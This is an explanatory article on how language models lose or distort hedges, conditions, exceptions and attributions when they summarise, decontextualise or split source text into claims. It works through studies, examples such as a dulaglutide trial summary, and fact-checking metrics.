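# How language models misstate hedged, conditional and qualified claims from source documents

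## What qualifies a claim, and how a summary can change it

People often use large language models to summarize a medical paper, put a radiology report into plain language or answer a question from a contract. The writer of the source document has usually limited the claims in it: a drug helped one group of patients, a diagnosis is only possible, a merger will go ahead if a regulator agrees. Models often drop or change these limits, so the output contains a claim that the source does not. The mistake is hard to spot because the topic, names and figures can all be right.

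A qualifier is any wording that limits a claim. The most familiar kind is the hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), a benchmark of hospital notes and pathology reports, separates the uncertainty cue from its target. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is the proposition that the patient has pneumonia. This distinction is useful because a model can keep the target but drop the cue, and searching the output for "pneumonia" would not reveal the error.

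Hedges are also vague, which makes it hard to judge whether a rewrite has kept one. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to give lower and upper bounds for how confident an AI model sounded in answers with various hedges. The English speakers' ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other five languages did. Replacing "probably" with "likely" may therefore change the meaning for some readers but not others.

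Other qualifiers limit what a claim covers or identify who makes it, without changing how strongly the writer commits to it. A condition is a circumstance on which a claim depends, usually introduced with "if", "unless" or "provided that", as in "Bank A will acquire Bank B if the regulator approves." An exception excludes cases from a general claim, as in "No professor except Mary came to the meeting", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005). An attribution assigns the claim to somebody. In the American Diabetes Association's *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, a statement about a drug trial, the paediatrics professor Silva Arslanian calls the findings "a potential breakthrough". A summary that omitted Arslanian's name would present that judgement as the Association's own. Scope is the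 range of people, doses, times, places or cases to which a claim applies, and phrases such as "through 26 weeks" limit it. Scope limits are probably the easiest qualifiers to lose because they look like detail.

### The dulaglutide summary

The trial Arslanian was discussing shows how much detail a summary can lose. Dulaglutide is a drug for type 2 diabetes that patients inject once a week. In *Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022), investigators randomly assigned 154 participants aged 10 to 17 to a placebo, a 0.75 mg dose or a 1.5 mg dose. After 26 weeks, the average level of glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over the preceding months, had risen by 0.6 percentage points in the placebo group and fallen by 0.6 points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher. The investigators concluded that either weekly dose was better than placebo at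 improving glycaemic control (control of blood sugar) over those 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they also took metformin or basal insulin. The drug had no effect on body-mass index (BMI).

Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, turned this into the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for glycaemic control in youths with type 2 diabetes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives this example from a comparison of 4,900 model summaries with the original texts. The summary kept the disease, the age group and the outcome, and the table sets out the rest.

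| | Investigators' conclusion | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg | absent |
| Schedule | once a week | absent |
| Comparison | better than placebo | "effective", compared with nothing |
| Duration | 26 weeks | absent |
| Other treatment | with or without metformin or basal insulin | absent |
| Tense | past, about the participants | present, about youths in general |
| BMI | no effect | absent |
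| Safety | no claim | "safe" |
| Use | no recommendation | "treatment option" |

Losing the clause about metformin and insulin matters little, because it mostly records who took part. Losing the comparison matters more, because a drug can work better than an inert injection and still be worse than the treatment a patient already has. The most serious change is the addition of "safe". The trial's abstract reports that the safety profile was consistent with the one known from adults and that gastrointestinal side effects were more common with dulaglutide than with placebo, but neither result amounts to a finding that the drug is safe.

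A short summary can keep these details. The American Diabetes Association's one-sentence summary for the public included the doses, the schedule, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the BMI finding. It is about forty words long, compared with eighteen for the model's sentence.

All participants had a BMI above the 85th percentile, but the abstract itself mentions this limit only in its description of methods, not in its conclusion. Whether "youths with type 2 diabetes" is too broad therefore depends on which part of the source one compares it with.

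In the table, the model changes the tense as part of turning the claim into a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "some", "most" or "75%". Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "children like sweets" may refer to some, most or all children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives a test for generics: "ravens are black" is not an acceptable answer to "how many ravens are black?"

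Peters and Chin-Yee count three changes as widening a conclusion. The first is replacing a quantified result with a generic claim. The second is moving from past to present tense, which extends a finding beyond the sample to the present. The third is turning a description into a recommendation. A claim in the output is called an overgeneralisation when its scope is broader than that of the source.

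### When shortening is harmless

Every summary leaves things out, so dropping a qualifier is not in itself an error. A sharper test is whether the source entails the summary sentence, meaning that the sentence is true in every situation in which the source is true. If so, the sentence adds no claim to the source.

A summary fails this test when the model removes a hedge or condition from a claim. "Possibly p" is true in many situations in which p is false, so it does not entail p. "If q, then p" does not entail p either. For example, "Bank A will acquire Bank B if the regulator approves" can be true even if the regulator refuses and the acquisition never happens. Someone's assertion of p also does not entail p, so a summary that drops the attribution fails the test too.

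Whether a summary can drop a scope limit without risking a false claim depends on the quantifier. If some members of a group have a property, then some members of any larger group containing it also have that property, so the summary can drop the limit. But if all members of the smaller group have the property, it does not follow that all members of the larger group do, because the others may lack it. *Monotonicity and reasoning with determiners*, a set of lecture notes on semantics, gives examples of both: "some tall boy laughs" entails "some boy laughs", but "every tall boy laughs" does not entail "every boy laughs". Likewise, "no tall boy laughs" does not entail "no boy laughs", because a shorter boy might laugh.

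A claim about "most" of a group, like a claim about "all" of it, can be true of that group but false of a larger group that includes it. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 20 of them adolescents, and a drug helps every adolescent and nobody else. The drug then helps most of the clinic's adolescents but only 20 of its 100 patients.

A limit can also apply to the property, in the other half of the sentence, where the pattern is different. "Most boys laugh loudly" entails "most boys laugh", and the same holds for "every" and "some". But "no boy laughs loudly" does not entail "no boy laughs", because some boys may be laughing quietly. Keeping such a limit therefore matters more in negative findings than in positive ones. "No participant had a severe reaction within 26 weeks" does not entail "no participant had a severe reaction", whereas "every participant improved within 26 weeks" entails "every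 participant improved".

Generics, such as "ravens are black", are harder to reword safely than any of these. As with "all", dropping a restriction is unsafe: "youths with type 2 diabetes benefit from the drug" does not entail "youths benefit from the drug". Adding a restriction is also unsafe. "All ravens are black" entails that albino ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not, since it can be true even if albino ravens are white. Because a single counterexample does not refute a generic, an overgeneralisation in this form is hard to prove.

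A shorter version of the dulaglutide result might read, "In one trial, dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control more than placebo did in youths with type 2 diabetes." This omits the doses, the weekly schedule, the duration and the other treatments, but the source still entails it, because it claims only that the drug did better in one trial, at some dose and over some period. The same omissions become damaging if the summary reads, "Dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control more than placebo does in youths with type 2 diabetes," since that sentence also covers doses and periods that nobody studied. The number of qualifiers a summary loses is therefore a poor guide to the harm done, unless one also considers the kind of sentence that lost them.

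### Ways to misstate a claim

Entailment also helps sort the ways an output can get a claim wrong. In the table, a weakened qualifier limits the claim less than it did in the source, and a strengthened qualifier limits it more.

| Change | Source | Output | Does the source entail the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier dropped | "possible pneumonia" | "pneumonia" | No |
| Qualifier weakened | "X may cause Y" | "X probably causes Y" | No |
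| Qualifier strengthened | "pneumonia is likely" | "pneumonia is possible" | Yes |
| Qualifier attached to the wrong claim | "The drug lowered blood sugar and may reduce weight" | "The drug may have lowered blood sugar and reduces weight" | No |
| Exception left out | "No professor except Mary came" | "No professor came" | No, it rules the output out |
| Hedge added | "The drug lowered blood sugar" | "The drug may have lowered blood sugar" | Yes |

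Dropping or weakening a hedge produces certainty inflation, which means stating a claim with more certainty than the source does. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures such shifts in sentences rewritten by models and includes an example from radiology. A report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) among the possible explanations for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, attributed the space to COPD outright. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early.

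Dropping an exception can turn a true statement into a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyzes "No professor except Mary came" as meaning that Mary was the only professor who came, so "No professor came" is false whenever the original is true. Dropping a hedge is less drastic, since a patient with possible pneumonia may well have it.

Misattachment is hard to detect because every word of the source can still be present. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, includes instructions for writing test articles that are likely to cause this error. In one sentence, Bank A is expanding its equities desk in London, and in the next it is opening a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A summariser may merge the two and report that the bank is expanding equities and fixed income in both cities. The same instructions call for heavily hedged business news,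 so that replacing "may acquire" with "will acquire" in a summary changes the story.

The two rows marked "yes" show a limit of the test. On the usual logical reading, p entails "possibly p", so a check that tests only whether the source entails the output will pass every needless hedge. But a patient who reads that a drug "may have" worked, when the trial showed that it did, has also been misinformed. Du and colleagues therefore record over-hedging separately from shifts towards certainty. They also separate both from outputs that omit the diagnosis, which leave no claim whose certainty can be compared.

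Models can also overstate by adding words or joining claims, even when they drop no particular qualifier. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes several recurring patterns in long reports that models wrote from many documents. One report stated that three techniques, deployed together, ensure that very large models stay fast. The evidence supported each technique in particular settings but included no test of all three at once. Another report overstated through its choice of verb, claiming that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differ between institutions. The evidence was that the method reduces the problem, and that performance still falls as the differences grow.

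### True sentences that mislead together

A summary can leave its reader with a false belief even if every sentence in it passes the entailment test. For example, a summary of the dulaglutide trial could say that youths who took the drug once a week had better blood-sugar control than youths on placebo. It could add that after 26 weeks, 51% of them had a glycated haemoglobin level below 7%, against 14% of the placebo group, and that the safety profile was consistent with the one reported in adults. The abstract entails all of these statements, but it also reports that the drug had no effect on BMI and that gastrointestinal side effects were more common with it. Without the BMI finding, a parent who knows that related drugs cause weight loss could easily assume that this one did so in the trial.

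The entailment test misses the problem because it checks only what the output contains. Singha Roy and colleagues make the same point about citations. They note that a claim may leave out other content from the documents it cites even when all of them support it. In one of their cases, a model concluded that a newer method of generating images looked more promising than the established one. The paper on Emu3, which uses the newer method, reports that human raters preferred it to SDXL, which uses the established one. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A report that cites only the human ratings can describe them accurately and still omit the lower score.

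*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that omission accounted for most of the misleading news previews it examined. Misleading headlines usually kept to the topic of the full story but distorted its perspective or implication. In these cases, adding the missing background or condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference. To decide which omissions matter, an editor has to consider what readers will assume without the missing information.

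### Faithfulness, truth and the model's own confidence

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and did not ask whether the original conclusions were well supported. They note that a broad generalisation can be reasonable when the evidence warrants it. If later trials established that dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people at every dose in use, Llama's sentence would be true but still unfaithful, because the paper's conclusion was narrower. Conversely, a faithful summary of a bad study will repeat the study's errors.

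A claim's qualifications, and whether a summary preserves them, are separate from calibration, which is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia". A model may assign a probability close to 1 to its reading of the report, but a faithful rewrite must still contain "possible", because the doubt is the radiologist's. Belem et al. and Du et al. both make this distinction before they measure anything.

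*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a calibration study, examined hedges as signs of a model's own errors rather than as part of a source's claim. It found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. As a way to tell wrong answers from right ones, hedging scored 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. A model with a higher score could still drop a radiologist's "possible" from a summary, and a model that hedged whenever its own answer was doubtful could add qualifiers that the source never had.

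## Decontextualisation: making a sentence stand alone without changing its meaning

Writers rarely repeat a qualifier in every sentence it limits. A trial report may state only once that the participants were adolescents. Even if a model copies a later sentence correctly, readers who see only that sentence can't tell that it is limited to adolescents. Decontextualisation addresses this by rewriting a sentence so that readers can understand it alone and it still means what it meant in its document.

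Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, gave the definition that later papers still use. Take a sentence *s* and its context *c*, the sentences that come before it. A new sentence *s′* is a valid decontextualisation of *s* if

1. a reader can interpret *s′* with no context at all, and
2. the truth-conditional meaning of *s′* with no context is the same as that of *s* in *c*.

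A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what must be the case for it to be true. In one example, someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. A stand-alone version of his reply has to name Croatia and the World Cup, but it doesn't have to convey that Croatia has never won, because Jon only implies that.

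Hedges, conditions and exceptions affect when a sentence is true, so a valid rewrite must keep them, even if the writer put them several sentences earlier. "The drug worked in adults" may imply that nobody has shown it to work in children, but a rewrite can lose that implication and still be valid. The definition also doesn't require a rewrite to keep a caveat from the *next* sentence, because *c* contains only what came before. Choi and colleagues assume that the time and place of reading stay the same, so words such as "thus far" need no editing. That assumption is reasonable for a search result but riskier for a summary that somebody reads two years later.

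### The Wikipedia data

Annotators saw a whole Wikipedia page with one sentence highlighted. They first decided whether the sentence could stand alone after minor changes. If so, they deleted, added or swapped words where needed, mostly by copying phrases from elsewhere on the page. The 28 annotators, all native English speakers in the United States, averaged four minutes per sentence. They produced one rewrite for each of 11,290 training sentences and five for each of 3,890 development and test sentences. In the training set, 60% of sentences needed an edit, 31% could stand as they were and 9% could not be fixed.

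Annotators agreed only modestly. On whether a sentence was fixable, Fleiss' kappa was 0.30 among crowd annotators and 0.51 among a group of experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only about 32.5% of individual edits matched an edit by another annotator. Much of this disagreement is probably harmless, since four of the paper's authors checked 100 of the crowd's rewrites and accepted the content of 89%. For instance, one annotator explained that *The American Baking Competition* is a reality show and another did not.

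Choi and colleagues chose their sample so that simple edits would make about 90% of the sentences stand alone. In a pilot, they had found news and fiction harder than encyclopedia text, and medical and mathematical articles harder than those on popular history or culture. The dataset therefore covers topics that need little background knowledge, and it probably contains few sentences like the dulaglutide result, whose meaning depends on half a dozen limits.

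### What each edit restores

Choi and colleagues counted the edits in 200 examples, some of which needed no edits. The last column of the table shows which edits restore a qualifier and which restore only a referent (the person or thing that a word refers to).

| Edit | Share of examples | Example | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or noun phrase | 40.5% | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | Usually only a referent |
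| Complete a name | 11.5% | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | A referent |
| Add a modifier to a noun phrase ("bridging") | 13% | "all fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" | Often scope |
| Add a phrase that modifies the whole sentence ("global scoping") | 7% | A film won the Palme d'Or "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" | Scope, or extra detail |
| Add background | 10% | "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" | Neither |
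| Remove a discourse marker | 3.5% | "For instance," deleted | Nothing |

The most common edit, replacing a vague phrase with what it refers to, can restore a claim's scope by accident when the phrase is part of a limit on the claim. In an example from the prompt for *FaithLens* (2025), a system for detecting unfaithful output, "In this state, people enjoyed certain rights" becomes "In the state of nature, people enjoyed certain rights". Readers can tell from the new phrase that the claim concerns a philosophers' hypothetical.

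Bridging, which adds a missing modifier, is more reliably useful. On its own, "In all fights, each round can be no longer than five minutes" is a claim about every combat sport, and the added modifier limits it to one organisation.

Global scoping is the natural place for a condition, because phrases such as "if the regulator approves", "in mice" or "according to the manufacturer" govern a whole sentence. Some added phrases matter more than others. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the statement that a film won the Palme d'Or is still true without the further detail that it won at Cannes in 2018. The added phrase matters more in another example, from a page on the constellation Gemini, which relates how Pollux begged Zeus to make the dead Castor immortal. Two annotators put "In Greek mythology" in front, without which the sentence reads as a report of fact, while others marked the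 sentence as impossible to fix. None of the examples in the table restores a hedge, a condition or an attribution. The 7% figure does not show how often annotators restored a condition, because it does not separate such phrases from ordinary places and dates.

Removing a discourse marker is the only edit on the list that only deletes text. Choi and colleagues' poster for the paper gives "However" as its example. On the usual account, this deletion is legitimate because "However, the drug had no effect on weight" is true in exactly the same cases as "The drug had no effect on weight". But it removes the signal that the sentence contrasts with something else. Deleting other connecting words can change whether a sentence is true. "Otherwise, the deposit is non-refundable" makes no sense alone, so an annotator might delete "otherwise", and the sentence would then mean that the deposit is never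 refundable.

### A clear sentence without its condition

Suppose a news story contains these three sentences:

> If the regulator approves, Bank A will acquire Bank B in March. Both banks have branches in Leeds. It will then close twelve of them.

To make the last sentence stand alone, an editor replaces "it" and "them" and deletes "then", which refers back to the acquisition. The result is "Bank A will close twelve of the Leeds branches of Bank A and Bank B." This has no unclear references, but it omits the condition that the regulator approves the acquisition. If the regulator refuses, the branches may all stay open, making the new sentence false even though the story was accurate. A valid version would be "If the regulator approves its acquisition of Bank B, Bank A will close twelve of the two banks' branches in Leeds." The condition appeared two sentences earlier, and "then" was the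 only word in the original sentence that referred to it.

An evaluation could easily pass the faulty version. Choi and colleagues trained T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on their data, and two of them judged whether 100 of its rewrites were "sufficiently and correctly" decontextualised. They counted a rewrite as sufficient once it had resolved every ambiguity about what its words referred to. The model succeeded in 67.5% of cases and human annotators in 78.5%. The judges also considered bridging phrases and dates, which both the model and the annotators sometimes missed. But the stated criterion is still about reference, and the bank sentence satisfies it.

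The model also had less context than the annotators. Its input was the page title, the section headings and the paragraph around the sentence, so it could not use a condition from an earlier section. Annotators in the pilot needed the full document for 10–20% of examples.

### What the two practical tests measured

Choi and colleagues then tested whether stand-alone sentences are useful. For 150 questions, raters compared different ways of presenting the same answer. They preferred the decontextualised sentence to the original by 730 ratings to 426, with 364 undecided, and to the full paragraph by 850 to 456, with 234 undecided. Human annotators wrote the decontextualised sentences.

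In one of the examples, raters tended to prefer a sentence that had lost an exception to the full paragraph it came from. The question was when England last reached the World Cup quarter-finals. According to the Wikipedia paragraph, England had won the Cup in 1966 and come fourth in 1990 and 2018. "Other than that", the team had reached the quarter-finals on nine occasions, most recently in 2002 and 2006. The annotator named the team in full and cut "other than that", so the resulting sentence gives 2006 as the latest quarter-final. The right answer when the page was written was 2018, because a team has to win a quarter-final to finish fourth. Choi and colleagues present the sentence as a success because, in their view, it gives enough evidence to answer the question.

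This is a single case, and nobody has counted how many others there are, but it shows that raters' preference for a sentence is weak evidence that its meaning is unchanged. Raters who compared two sentences had no paragraph to check them against, and even those who had it could still choose the shorter, wrong answer.

In the preprocessing test, T5-11B rewrote sentences from about 7,000 Wikipedia documents, and a search system searched them for answers. The rewritten sentences performed nearly as well as standard 100-word passages, with a tenth of the computation. A passage counted as correct if it contained the answer string, so one that had lost an "unless" would score as well as one that had kept it.

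### Adding enough, but not too much

The same problem arises in fact-checking. Many systems split a model's answer into small claims, called subclaims, and look for evidence for each. A subclaim such as "She won a medal in 1986" can't be checked without knowing who "she" is. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two criteria for how much context to add.

*Decontextuality* is Choi and colleagues' definition again, so the rewritten claim must have the meaning that the original had in context. *Minimality* tells the system which rewrite to choose when several meet that requirement. If *M* is the set of such rewrites and *E(m)* is the set of documents that fully support rewrite *m*, the best choice is

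*m\** = argmax |*E(m)*| over all *m* in *M*,

or in words, the version that the largest number of documents would confirm. Their example is the footballer Ann Jansson. Her name alone could refer to someone else, and "the Swedish footballer" settles the matter. Adding her date of birth and her club would also identify her, but an accurate article about her medal might mention neither and would then fail to support the claim.

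Gunjal and Durrett tested how often extra detail does this kind of damage by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 812 claims from long ChatGPT answers. They used two prompts, a simple one with examples and one from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system. Where a rewrite added a second fact from the same answer, the model wrote an article that supported the rest of the answer but not that fact. Gunjal and Durrett then counted the cases where an automatic checker accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite. This happened for 3.9% of claims with the SAFE prompt and 13.4% with the simple one. They read these cases and found that many of the additions were necessary, which left 1.7% and 9.6% of claims with too much added.

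A second experiment tested the opposite mistake, adding too little. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. Gunjal and Durrett also compared their own method, in which the model first decides whether the subject's name is ambiguous and then adds a short description. They judged 25 claims by hand.

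| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Average length (words) | Judged minimal | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original subclaim | 68.7% | 7.6 | not judged | not judged | not judged |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 9.9 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Two-step method | 74.7% | 15.0 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

The SAFE prompt never added too much information but left three quarters of the claims ambiguous. The simple prompt left fewer claims ambiguous but added too much information to more than half. The two-step method fell between them on accuracy and produced the most claims that avoided both faults, although 25 claims is a very small sample.

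A claim with many limits makes both criteria hard to satisfy, although they cannot conflict in principle because minimality only chooses among rewrites that already have the right meaning. Suppose a claim has six limits, as the dulaglutide result did, and an article about the trial mentions each of them with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. Only about a quarter of articles (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) would then mention all six and fully support the claim. A checker would reject the claim against the rest without showing which detail was missing. The obvious fix, cutting details until more articles support the claim, may remove a limit that the claim needs.

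The conflict is sharper for some kinds of sentence than for others, much as in ordinary summarising. Each detail added to a report of one trial is one more thing to confirm, but a limit added to a claim about "all" cases leaves less to confirm. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is false in most of the world, whereas "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15" is much easier to support. A condition works the same way, since evidence that Bank A will close the branches whatever happens also supports the claim that it will do so if the regulator approves. Minimality as defined would therefore favour keeping such limits, but an instruction simply to add as little as possible would not.

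Gunjal and Durrett tested only ambiguity about who or what a claim concerns, and they say other kinds of ambiguity remain to be studied. Their method looks for a distinguishing profession, birth year or location. Dulaglutide has a unique name, so the method would find nothing to clarify in "Dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control", even if the sentence had lost qualifications that were in the source.

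### Later methods and their scores

Kane and Schubert (2023), in *Get the Gist?*, replaced Choi and colleagues' thousands of training examples with a prompt containing 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo made one type of edit at a time, first bracketing the words to change and then changing them. An automatic check compared the text outside the brackets before and after the edit, and passed it if the two versions shared at least half of their distinct words. A ten-word sentence that lost "mostly" would pass with an overlap of 0.9.

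The system's 1,000 rewrites were scored with SARI, which compares the words a system adds and deletes with those that human annotators added and deleted. The system scored 31 for additions and 21 for deletions, while a human annotator scored 55 and 59. Only about 15% of the words the system deleted matched the annotators' deletions. Some of the unmatched deletions may have been qualifiers, but SARI gives a qualifier such as "may" the same weight as any other word.

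Two of the paper's authors also judged 100 pairs of rewrites and found 74.5% of the model's valid, compared with 87.5% of the human ones. Their instructions explained "valid" as being in a form that a reader can understand without context, which covers the first half of the definition but not whether the meaning is the same. The reported failures fit this reading: 15 unresolved noun phrases or pronouns, four missing modifiers and two discourse markers left in. For a separate set of telephone conversations, the guidelines gave annotators a sample rewrite that drops a qualifier. Someone is asked what sports they like to watch and replies "Baseball mostly", and the approved rewrite is "I like to watch baseball."

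Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, argue that earlier methods miss relations such as cause, condition and contrast, and that a sentence without them may mislead. Their system splits a paragraph into clause-sized units, finds the units in the target sentence that depend on context, and selects other units that have a useful relation to them. A language model then rewrites the sentence to include the selected units. The useful relations include condition and contrast but not attribution, so a claim that the source credits to a manufacturer could still appear as plain fact.

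All the main scores compare outputs with Choi and colleagues' human rewrites. With GPT-4o, the system reached a SARI of 0.50, against 0.37 for a plain prompt and 0.52 for the trained T5-11B. Its BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, was 0.94, against 0.93 for the plain prompt. The other four scores measure overlap in words or characters. A lost condition would lower these scores only if the annotators had restored it, and then by no more than any other missing phrase of similar length. A system that restored a condition the annotators had not would lose marks. Deng and colleagues mention this risk as a reason for leaving some relations out.

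In one example, the source sentence describes JJ, a character in a crime drama, as her team's liaison with the media. The system's rewrite added that she works "mostly" out of police stations and field offices "but also accompanies the team on raids", a contrast that appears later in the source paragraph. The paper presents this rewrite as a good example in one place and lists it among the errors in another. The human version given with the errors leaves out the contrast but includes JJ's full name and the title of the show.

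More recent systems represent qualifiers separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits a claim into a core statement and its qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes one core with two qualifiers, and if only the year is wrong, the claim gets two thirds of the credit instead of none. This eases the conflict between completeness and minimality, but the score covers only what the output contains. If the output never mentioned overseas departments, there would be no qualifier to mark as wrong, and the omission would count only if the checker rejected the core. *Clarify, Then Focus* (Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues, 2026) rewrites customer-service calls as short statements and tags each one as, for example, an actual event or a future intention. The evaluation measured how well the tagged statements helped models predict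 when a company should stop offering a product, which is weak evidence of whether each condition was preserved.

A more direct test is to remove the condition deliberately. In *CondRelBench*, Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026) show a model a source text and then a claim from it with the condition kept, replaced, removed or contradicted. In one example, the source reports that having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. If the claim omits the mutation, the model should answer that there is not enough evidence. They found that models often accepted the claim with its condition intact but answered incorrectly once the condition was removed or altered, and that overall accuracy frequently hid these failures.

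## Splitting answers into separately checked claims

Some claims in an answer of several paragraphs may agree with the source while others do not, so a single verdict is rarely appropriate. Splitting the answer into subclaims, called decomposition, allows partial credit and helps locate errors. But the splitter, usually a language model, rewrites the answer before the check begins and can lose qualifiers, just as a summariser can.

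### From answer to score

The historical model for these systems is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the accuracy of biographies written by language models. As Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, it works as follows:

1. Split the passage into sentences.
2. Have a language model break each sentence into subclaims, guided by worked examples.
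3. Retrieve passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and have a model decide whether they support each subclaim.
4. Divide the number of supported subclaims by the total number of subclaims.

The result reflects the answer's accuracy only if the subclaims together mean what the answer means. Suppose the release notes for a program contain these three sentences:

> Version 4.2 came out on 3 March. It adds a dark mode. The update may fix the crash if the cache is cleared.

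One answer repeats all three statements faithfully. Another repeats the first two but ends with "The update fixes the crash." The first answer should score 3/3 and the second 2/3.

Now suppose the splitter turns the qualified sentence into "The update fixes the crash". Both answers then yield the same three subclaims. The checker correctly finds no support for the third, so both answers score 67%. The faithful answer loses a third of its marks because of the splitter's error.

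The opposite error, passing an overclaim, can happen when a method also extracts claims from the reference text and compares the two lists. If the splitter strips the qualifiers there too, the release notes will seem to support the overclaim. The error can also happen if the splitter leaves out the statement about the crash, perhaps because it was instructed to skip predictions.

| What the splitter does | Faithful answer | Overclaiming answer |
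|---|---|---|
| Keeps every qualifier | 3/3 (100%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Strips the qualifiers from the answer | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Strips them from the answer and the source | 3/3 (100%) | 3/3 (100%) |
| Leaves out the statement about the crash | 2/2 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) |

In each of the three faulty cases, the two answers get the same score, even though the checker makes no mistakes.

### The same text with different scores

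Wanner and colleagues used different methods to split the same biographies into claims, taking 500 biographies from each of 12 language models. The biographies' FActScores changed with the method, so a model's apparent accuracy depends partly on how its text is split.

"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" compares methods of splitting text into subclaims using DecompScore, the average number of subclaims per passage that the original sentences support. The paper's own method scored 42.3, FActScore's prompt about 32, and the prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, 20.0. For their method, the researchers split 21 example sentences by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts give one property of a thing or one relation between things. The examples seemed to matter more than the instructions, since two prompts with different wording but the same examples produced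 similar subclaims.

DecompScore gives a point for each supported subclaim, so it rewards fine splitting even when that separates a claim from its conditions. A splitter that keeps a condition attached to its claim gets one point, while one that cuts the same sentence into three supported fragments gets three. The WiCE prompt produced the fewest unsupported subclaims, only 0.2 per biography, but scored lowest because its subclaims were larger. Fine splitting may do little harm in biographies, but contracts and trial reports contain more conditions that it could remove.

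Wanner and colleagues also recommend discarding any subclaim that the original sentence does not support. This would correct the scoring in the example above. The faithful answer never stated that the update fixes the crash, so the filter would remove that subclaim and the score would rise to 2/2. The overclaiming answer did state it, so its score would remain 2/3. But nothing would then check what the faithful answer did say about the crash. The filter also depends on a model detecting that the subclaim has dropped "may" and "if".

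### When splitting makes the check less accurate

Splitting an answer into claims could lose some detail and still be worthwhile if small claims were much easier to check. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by comparing verdicts on whole texts with verdicts assembled from subclaims. They split the texts with the FActScore and WiCE prompts and with VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models built to compare a claim with a text.

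| Texts | Checker | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three splitters helped the weak checker slightly, but all three made the strong one worse. On the longer ChatGPT answers, the results were mixed. FActScore's prompt produced the most subclaims, nearly nine per answer against about five for the others, and lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than seven points. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, had already reported almost no change for GPT-4 and no consistent gain for specialised checkers. Splitting multiplied the time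 and cost by two to four.

The way Hu and colleagues combined the scores shows how one bad subclaim can sink an answer. The checkers gave each subclaim a support score between 0 and 1, and the answer passed if the harmonic mean was above 0.5. Suppose the three subclaims about the update score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.63, but their harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.25,

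so the answer fails. If the 0.1 is there only because the splitter removed "may" and "if", the system has rejected a faithful answer.

Hu and colleagues then read cases in which the verdict on the whole text was right and the verdict after splitting was wrong. They sorted the splitting errors into four categories:

- **Omission of context** means losing a key detail or a logical relation, such as cause or contrast.
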